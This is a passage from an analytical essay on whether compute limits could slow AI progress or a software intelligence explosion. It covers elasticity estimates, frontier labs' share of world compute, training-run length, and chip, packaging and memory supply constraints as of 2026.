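Here A is the current quality of algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is a CES function in which labor includes both human and AI researchers. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If compute is fixed and σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. But if φ exceeds 1, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier studies found possible.

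One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, comes from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. Each 1% fall in that relative price went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, giving a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

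Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run, because experiments close to the size of the largest models take more compute as those models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. In economic theory, this elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

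Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was a third of training compute for every firm and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

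*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the other 90%. An error in the ratio would not bias the elasticity if the error were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

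### How fast research could go on fixed compute

Even with an elasticity below 1, research could speed up a great deal before compute capped its pace. With equal weights and unlimited researchers, the cap in a CES model is twice today's pace at an elasticity of 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing to argue that a software explosion could end early. Tom Davidson objected to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

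Davidson points out that such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could increase research labor by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster too. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. He cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first but later invent production methods that suit the new mix of labor and capital. The redesigns that save memory bandwidth are a small example. Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganize their own research in days or weeks.

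He also argued that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed. This is good evidence against the objection that only near-frontier experiments count and are therefore a strict bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about research on fixed compute, because total compute and research staff both grew rapidly over those years.

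In the Forethought note, Davidson settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) by a factor of 100,000 within a year. He chose the elasticity range partly by ruling out values that implied a maximum speed-up below tenfold, which he judged implausible based on conversations with AI researchers. This is a reasonable use of expert judgment, but it means that the elasticity isn't independent evidence for the speed-up.

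The ceilings also depend on how scarce compute is today. In the formula that gives a sixfold ceiling, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 2.4-fold, and reducing the weight to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 20-fold. So even if we knew the elasticity exactly, we couldn't calculate how far research could accelerate from that alone.

Forecasts are possible but depend heavily on judgment. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and an about 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Cunningham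 and colleagues suggest an experiment in which AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute, though they admit it would be expensive.

### Algorithms that need large amounts of compute

Better algorithms can also depend on compute because some of them help only in large training runs. An earlier study had estimated that developers in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They trained small models with and without various improvements from the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Other innovations, for which they relied on published estimates, contributed another factor of less than 10, so the total gain at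 small scale was under 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Developers also learned to divide compute better between larger models and more data, which matters more as training runs grow. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer and the better division of compute account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

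If this is right, part of what looks like progress in algorithms came from growth in compute, and someone who had stopped buying compute in 2012 would have gained much less from the next decade of research. The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models. The models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, while Kimi K2.6 has a trillion.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

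> AI capability = min(A, T) × T

While T is larger than A, better algorithms improve capability in proportion. Once A catches up, further improvements do nothing until someone adds compute. But the paper also offers a less restrictive explanation for the findings. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't judge from the historical record how successful that search would be, because the largest developers have never had to make it.

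### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a single production function for AI research. Instead, they ask how strongly a small improvement in AI feeds back into further improvement, whatever the underlying formula is. Progress can accelerate without more compute or human labor if

> return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

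Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. A shortage of any complement lowers the middle term. If AI agents can do only part of a researcher's job, human labor becomes the bottleneck. Extra compute for AI researchers then becomes less valuable, a point for which Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones. If agents can do the whole job but have to wait for experimental results, the bottleneck is compute for experiments.

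The estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate uses a return to research of 1. It uses 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability. The remaining term, the effect of capability on research productivity, must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

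To estimate the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model made them four times as productive. AI models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when any benefit was still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is likely lower.

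They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback is getting stronger. However, the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. They list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year (for small training runs) to tenfold. At tenfold, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, below their 9%. But if the engineers' productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold.

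Progress may also come in "growth spurts". Suppose training requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, so overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of each process. This behaves like a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5. If both processes use the same amount of compute at the start, reducing one to zero would only double overall efficiency. In a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human experts kept producing improvements for longer.

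*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1. In its model, AI becomes more efficient when each unit of compute does more research, and more capable when it can do tasks that only humans could do before. Only gains in capability reduce the share of tasks that still need people. The paper deliberately leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments out of the model, so its results can't show whether those shortages would stop an intelligence explosion.

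### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

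In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas are to find, and its rate eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress also slows and can't make up the difference.

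They tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, as the model requires. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

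One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then slows. AI agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on such tasks would take seven years longer than the old trend suggests. The delay is greater for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to come after the slowdown. The length of the delays is more informative than the dates, which depend on the trend up to 2025 and on one company's plans.

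The result barely changes if human researchers also contribute to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues combined labor and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function and found that halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The flattening they saw in the data would have a larger effect. If it continues, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

The model excludes a software intelligence explosion by assuming that compute is the only constraint on research into algorithms. If AI researchers turn out to be good substitutes for experimental compute, the projected delays would hold only until AI took over enough of the research.

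## How compute can outgrow its inputs for a time

The world's total compute can grow only as fast as its slowest input, but a single user's compute can grow faster if that user takes a larger share of the total. A teaching model on the website of a Stanford course does not include this possibility. In the model, chip production grows 45% a year, network connections 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%, and AI compute grows at the lowest of these rates. Energy is therefore the bottleneck in the model and limits compute growth to 15% a year.

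OpenAI's data centers had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity had grown 15% a year, it would have reached only 0.26 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

The course page calls the model a "pedagogical toy", and some of its errors are easy to fix. It leaves out energy efficiency, although 15% more power for chips that are 40% more efficient would allow 61% more compute. The 28% for memory bandwidth is the improvement from one generation of chips to the next, so it doesn't include growth in the number of chips. The 15% growth rate for energy is a less obvious mistake. It may be right for some broad total that includes the grid, but AI uses only a small part of that total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.

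A user with a small share of a slow-growing supply can grow faster than the supply for a time. Suppose a user takes 1% of a power supply that grows 15% a year, and needs 2.2 times as much power each year. It would need the entire supply after about seven years, or after about three and a half if it started at 10%. Local shortages can stop it sooner, but we can't predict when from the growth rate of the total supply.

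The same arithmetic applies to chips:

> one user's compute = world compute × the user's share

World compute has no fixed ceiling, but a share of it can't exceed 100%. A share *s* that grows by a factor *r* each year reaches 100% after ln(1/*s*) / ln *r* years.

### The leading developers' share of world compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, estimates how much of the world's compute the leading developers already use. It converts OpenAI's gigawatts into H100-equivalents using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each type needs. The result is about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in those two years while its power grew 9.5-fold, and more efficient chips account for the difference.

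Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. By one estimate, OpenAI had 10–15% of the operational total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) updated the estimates for five developers. The last column below shows each updated estimate divided by 16 million.

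| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

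Together they used about 38% of the world's operational compute, or 51% if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and other uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

The intervals are wide because the developers disclose little. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. OpenAI's own figures are ambiguous because they could refer to the computing equipment alone or to whole facilities. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% probability to computing equipment alone. If the figures refer to whole facilities, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

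World compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled, according to You's estimates. The gap between these growth rates is less certain than the growth itself. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud services. This method gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the other estimate of 1.74 million, but 506,000 for the end of 2024 instead of 384,000. The spending-based figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, only slightly faster than the world's.

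Newer data make it more likely that the leaders are gaining share. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by only about 70% a year.

A developer can also shift compute between its own uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's compute bill was 3.8 times as large in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. The part spent on training, research and internal use grew about 4.9-fold, from roughly half of the bill to two-thirds. This source of growth is nearly used up, because even if Anthropic stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would get only a one-time increase of half.

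### Outbidding other users

A developer can raise its share of the world's compute by buying newly made chips before others do or by outbidding whoever uses the existing ones. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world total. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and about half of xAI's.

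Bidding of this kind raises prices. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026 and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. After such a rise, a developer that wants to quadruple its compute has to spend about 5.2 times as much. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded that capacity, it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and paid far more than under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

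Such growth could soon run out of room, as an example from You shows. Suppose the two largest developers together hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% within five, and would reach 100% during the sixth.

Growth in the other users' compute would slow well before then. Their compute still grows 2.75-fold in the first year of this scenario but only 1.3-fold in the fifth, although the world total is still tripling. Many of these users hold long-term contracts, and Google and Meta own their chips, so the two developers' share would probably level off far below 100%. If it stopped at 50%, their compute could outgrow the world total for a little over three years.

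They would have even less time if world compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will eventually grow at that rate too. Two developers that together started with 20% of world compute and quadrupled their own compute each year would then reach 50% in two years and 100% in about three and a half.

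### After the share stops rising

Once a developer's share is constant, its compute grows at the same rate as the world's. In You's illustration, annual growth drops from fourfold to threefold, and the doubling time lengthens from 6 months to about 7.6 months. By You's estimate, capital expenditure would have to more than double every year to restore fourfold growth. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

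But he expects compute to keep growing, though more slowly, even if spending stops rising, because each year's new chips add to those already running. Suppose the last year's purchases added 2 units of compute, tripling the world's total from 1 to 3. If annual spending then stays flat and chips' price-performance improves by 30% a year, purchases add 2.6 units the next year, then 3.4, then 4.4. Ignoring chips that wear out, total compute grows 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold, and its growth approaches 1.3-fold a year in the long run. Developers could also keep training new models and testing new methods on whatever compute they had.

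### Longer training runs

Training for longer also gets more compute out of the same chips. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale.

*The longest training run*, which Epoch AI published in 2022, explains why this can't continue for long. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline has to choose when to buy chips and start. An early start gives the run more time, but on worse chips. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g* and the run lasts *L* years, then

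> training compute ∝ *L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. With the hardware trend of the time (*g* = 0.28), the best length was about three and a half years. Better algorithms also favor a late start, so their growth rate adds to *g*. In Epoch AI's later figures, price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.30) and algorithms improve threefold (1.10). The sum is 1.40, which gives a best length of 8.6 months (90% interval: 6 to 14 months). If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach that length around May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

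A slowdown in research would raise this ceiling by making longer runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the formula would allow runs of 17 months.

But developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program for Harvard students, compared the model with data on 95 training runs. The runs used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years on average, and longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones, though the model predicts they would. New chips come out every year or two, so a developer who waits a few months usually gains nothing in hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run, which makes it cheaper to use many of them for a short time.

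These are good objections to the model as a description of how developers behave, but they do little to weaken the case for a limit on the length of training runs. The longest run in the data lasted six months. In reply to the objections, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. Competition between products gives developers a separate reason to keep runs short.

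Llama 3.1's training run took 72 days. Extending it to a year would multiply its compute by five, which equals one year of growth at a fivefold annual rate. After that, developers need more or faster chips to maintain the same rate. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to annual increases of 1.69-fold in the number of chips, 1.53-fold in training time and 1.41-fold in the speed of each chip. Without the increase in training time, a developer would have to increase its number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold to match that growth.

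### Shorter numbers

Lower precision, which means using shorter numbers, has the firmest limit. Switching from 16 bits to 8 doubled an H100's speed. If each further halving, to 4 bits, then 2, then 1, also doubled speed, the total gain over 16-bit numbers would be 16-fold. That would sustain fourfold annual growth for two years, and the move to 8 bits has already used up six months of those two years.

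Even this is generous, because operations on shorter numbers are also less exact. A commenter on *The longest training run* noted that a model moved to lower precision may work unchanged, may need design changes to stop its internal values from exploding, or may not work at all.

Most of this gain doesn't appear in the figures for OpenAI and its competitors because of how analysts count chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations, whatever precision its owner uses. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same H100s therefore does twice as many operations with the same number of H100-equivalents. Its training compute in FLOP does rise, so part of the growth in training compute can come from lower precision.

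### What rising shares mean for forecasts

The prediction claim is based on past growth, but the same past growth can have different causes. A developer whose compute has quadrupled every year might have held a constant share of a world total that also quadrupled, or a rising share of a total that tripled. The developer's growth looks the same in both cases until its share stops rising. Only the first case shows that the supply of chips, power and capital has ever grown as fast as the developer's compute.

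Frontier training looks more like the second. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in frontier training compute since 2020 at 4.8-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the growing stock accounts for only a little over half of the trend. The remaining factor of about 2.1 a year has to come from longer runs, larger shares of the stock and better use of each chip, all of which have ceilings. This split is rough because some developers train on other companies' chips, and it's unclear how much of the remainder came from rising shares. With run length held constant, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2-fold a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3. The lower end matches the growth of the stock, which would mean no gain in share.

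A forecast can avoid this problem by projecting total supply and shares separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that world compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It separately projected that the two or three largest developers would each reach a 15–20% share. The first projection implies about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold. A developer's rising share is not evidence that factories, power plants and investors can sustain that growth in supply.

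## Chips and memory

Once a developer's share of world compute stops rising, its compute can grow only as fast as manufacturers add chips. A few companies control each step of chip production, and some steps take years to expand.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia's alone provide over 60% of total capacity, according to Epoch AI. None of the four manufactures its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the main components they buy: logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

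A logic wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, prints many copies of a processor before cutting it into separate dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the wafers for all four designers. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. During packaging, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon. The wiring in this layer is dense enough to carry data between them at the speed AI requires. TSMC calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS).

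New fabs take two to three years to build, but packaging can expand faster. In 2024 TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS packaging output from about 14,500 wafers a month to about 34,000 within a year, and then by 60% a year through 2026. Even so, a packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many vendors.

Memory makers can increase their HBM output quickly by shifting capacity from DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones. This shift accounted for much of the two- to threefold rise in HBM output that Epoch AI expected for 2024. Increasing the total supply of memory requires new production lines and more lithography machines, which are in short supply.

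### How fast supply has grown

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the world's AI computing capacity. Some describe the capacity that manufacturers sell in a given period, and others describe the total stock.

| What grew | Period | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1) |
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 |
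| Capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 |
| Capacity added over the year | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7 |
| Total stock | 2025 | about 3 |

In January 2026 Epoch AI presented its figure of 3.3-fold annual growth as growth in total available capacity, but it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 for a later period. A year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

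The surge in 2023 came mostly from Nvidia's H100, whose sales rose from about 32,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to about 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Growth has been slower since then, and there are some signs that it is still slowing. But Epoch AI notes that these signs are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

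The total stock has been growing faster than sales because it started small. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If they sell 2.5 times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold.

Supply can grow unevenly from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The third-quarter total is about 60% of what all manufacturers together sold in an average quarter of 2025. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65%, and a shift to more powerful models provided the rest of the increase.

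Better chips reduce the number of chips needed for growth, but not by much. Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024. A year later it sold about 541,000 of the newer B300, with 1.7 times the total computing capacity. But a B300 contains two large processor dies and an H200 only one, so capacity per die rose by only about 26%. At that rate of improvement, 2.5-fold growth in capacity takes about twice as many dies every year. At today's growth rates, exponential growth in AI compute therefore requires exponential growth in chip production.

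The amount of useful work AI can do may be growing faster than computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. A likely reason is that memory bandwidth, which often limits agents, has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. The 4.6-fold growth is still well below the tenfold annual growth in Epoch AI's measures of demand.

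### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the scarcest component in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80–85%. By then they were running short of HBM.

HBM was easier for American designers to get in 2024 because they could take share from Chinese companies, which were buying a large part of it. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. New US export controls then ended most sales to China, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the HBM in the world. They can no longer grow by displacing other buyers, only as fast as memory makers can increase production.

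A comparison of two Nvidia chips suggests how fast the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to grow. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the H200 has 141, but the B300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so memory per unit of compute fell by about a fifth. If this is typical of a year's progress, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing capacity requires about twice as much HBM each year. Yet in 2024 an analyst firm expected HBM production to grow by only 45% a year until 2028, and SK Hynix expected demand to grow by 60%. AI compute has grown much faster than these forecasts allowed for.

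Memory has also become the largest part of the cost of making a chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The increase is likely but not certain, because the ranges for the two dates (42–62% and 54–73%) would overlap if all the cost estimates were wrong in the least favorable direction. The four designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in spending.

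Memory makers can still take capacity from DRAM, but that leaves less for people who buy phones and computers. According to *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* in The Indian Express, AI companies get first access to memory through long-term deals, and the shortage is raising the prices of smartphones and laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued on a podcast that DRAM is wasted in personal computers that use it 5% of the time. OpenAI would benefit if more DRAM went to data centers, but he has a point, because many users can share memory there. But moving memory from homes to data centers is another gain that can't be repeated indefinitely.

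AI has more room to expand in logic wafers. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, while phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding those buyers, without waiting for new fabs, much as Apple took around 90% of TSMC's newest wafers in 2023. But if AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total capacity grew by 20% a year, AI would use all of that capacity in a little over four years. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

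Shortages can also spread to parts that used to be plentiful. AI agents rely heavily on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in every computer, to coordinate their work. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one CPU for every AI processor, whereas chatbots need one for every twelve. A move from chatbots to agents would therefore increase demand for CPUs twelvefold even if the number of AI processors stayed the same.

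### What prices show

In most markets, a shortage raises prices and high prices attract new production. The first of these has clearly happened with AI chips. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, a spring 2026 article from *The Economist* carried by Hindustan Times, reported that the 30% rise in rental prices extended even to the H100. That chip was launched in 2022, and newer chips that do more work per dollar would normally have made it cheaper to rent. Customers were renting H100s because they couldn't get anything newer.

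Some companies paid more for chips and also rationed their services. In March 2026 Anthropic began restricting use of its models at busy times, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free up computing power. In April the programming site GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions for its AI assistant. Prices understate the shortage because some customers couldn't buy more at the advertised price.

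Memory prices have probably risen much more. Micron's revenue rose 379% in the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. No memory maker can multiply its output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

Such increases have little effect on demand from AI companies because components are a small part of what they pay for a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, half of it for memory, and sells for about $37,000, based on its chip sales data. If memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost $3,200 more to produce, which is less than 9% of its selling price. Memory makers can therefore charge far more before buyers of AI chips cut back, and makers of cheap phones and laptops are likely to cut back first.

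### Why suppliers expand slowly

Suppliers have increased their investment in response, but much less than their customers have. *The Economist* examined the spending plans of about 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. These suppliers raised their combined capital spending by half between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, five large cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) tripled theirs to more than $750 billion. The suppliers planned to invest less than a third of that amount.

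The difference in levels means little, because cloud companies' spending includes chip designers' profits. A chip that sells for $37,000 but costs $6,400 to make doesn't require $37,000 of new factories. The difference in growth rates is more worrying, because supply kept growing quickly through 2025 partly by manufacturers moving capacity from other products to AI. Once they have moved that capacity, they need new factories to keep increasing supply.

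TSMC planned about $55 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 34% from 2025, and analysts expected $65 billion in 2027. Capital spending has fallen from about half of TSMC's sales in 2022 to a third, so the company could apparently afford to build more. From 2014 to 2023, its capital spending grew by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by only 8%. If that ratio holds, increasing spending by 34% a year would increase capacity by about 18% a year. At that rate, 2.5-fold growth in AI compute would require better chips and a rapidly growing share of the wafers.

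TSMC has reason to be cautious. A fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its owner has to pay for it whether or not customers still want the chips when it opens. Phone makers can buy unused logic wafers at a lower price, but advanced packaging facilities have few other uses because almost all demand for them comes from AI. Memory makers also remember 2023, when they had too much capacity and prices collapsed.

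Suppliers also risk more by building too much capacity than by building too little. Overbuilding leaves them with idle factories and lower prices, while underbuilding loses them some sales but raises the price of the rest. A cautious supplier would normally lose customers to competitors, but TSMC has few rivals in advanced wafers and packaging, and HBM has only three large producers, so customers can't easily switch.

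Suppliers also struggle to predict demand. At an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026, Altman warned that many of them were planning around the same few buyers, as Duprey reported in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (2026). According to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese report on his remarks, Altman said that when the industry had essentially one chip supplier, manufacturers could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need and plan accordingly. Now, he said, there are several suppliers, and each assumes that OpenAI will buy all of its chips.

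Suppose OpenAI expects to need a million chips and discusses this with three designers. If each plans to supply the full million, together they will ask manufacturers for enough wafers and memory to make three million. The risk of overordering is greater because there are few large buyers. Five cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

Altman's warning and his earlier call for TSMC to "just build more capacity" could both be right. According to Fakti.bg, he still saw supply lagging behind demand in the short term and expected demand to keep rising in the long term. But factories begun during a shortage open two or three years later, when they might all be competing for the same orders. The warning doesn't prove that suppliers are building too much. If they suspect that buyers' forecasts are inflated, they may discount those forecasts too heavily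 and build too little.

### How long the shortage could last

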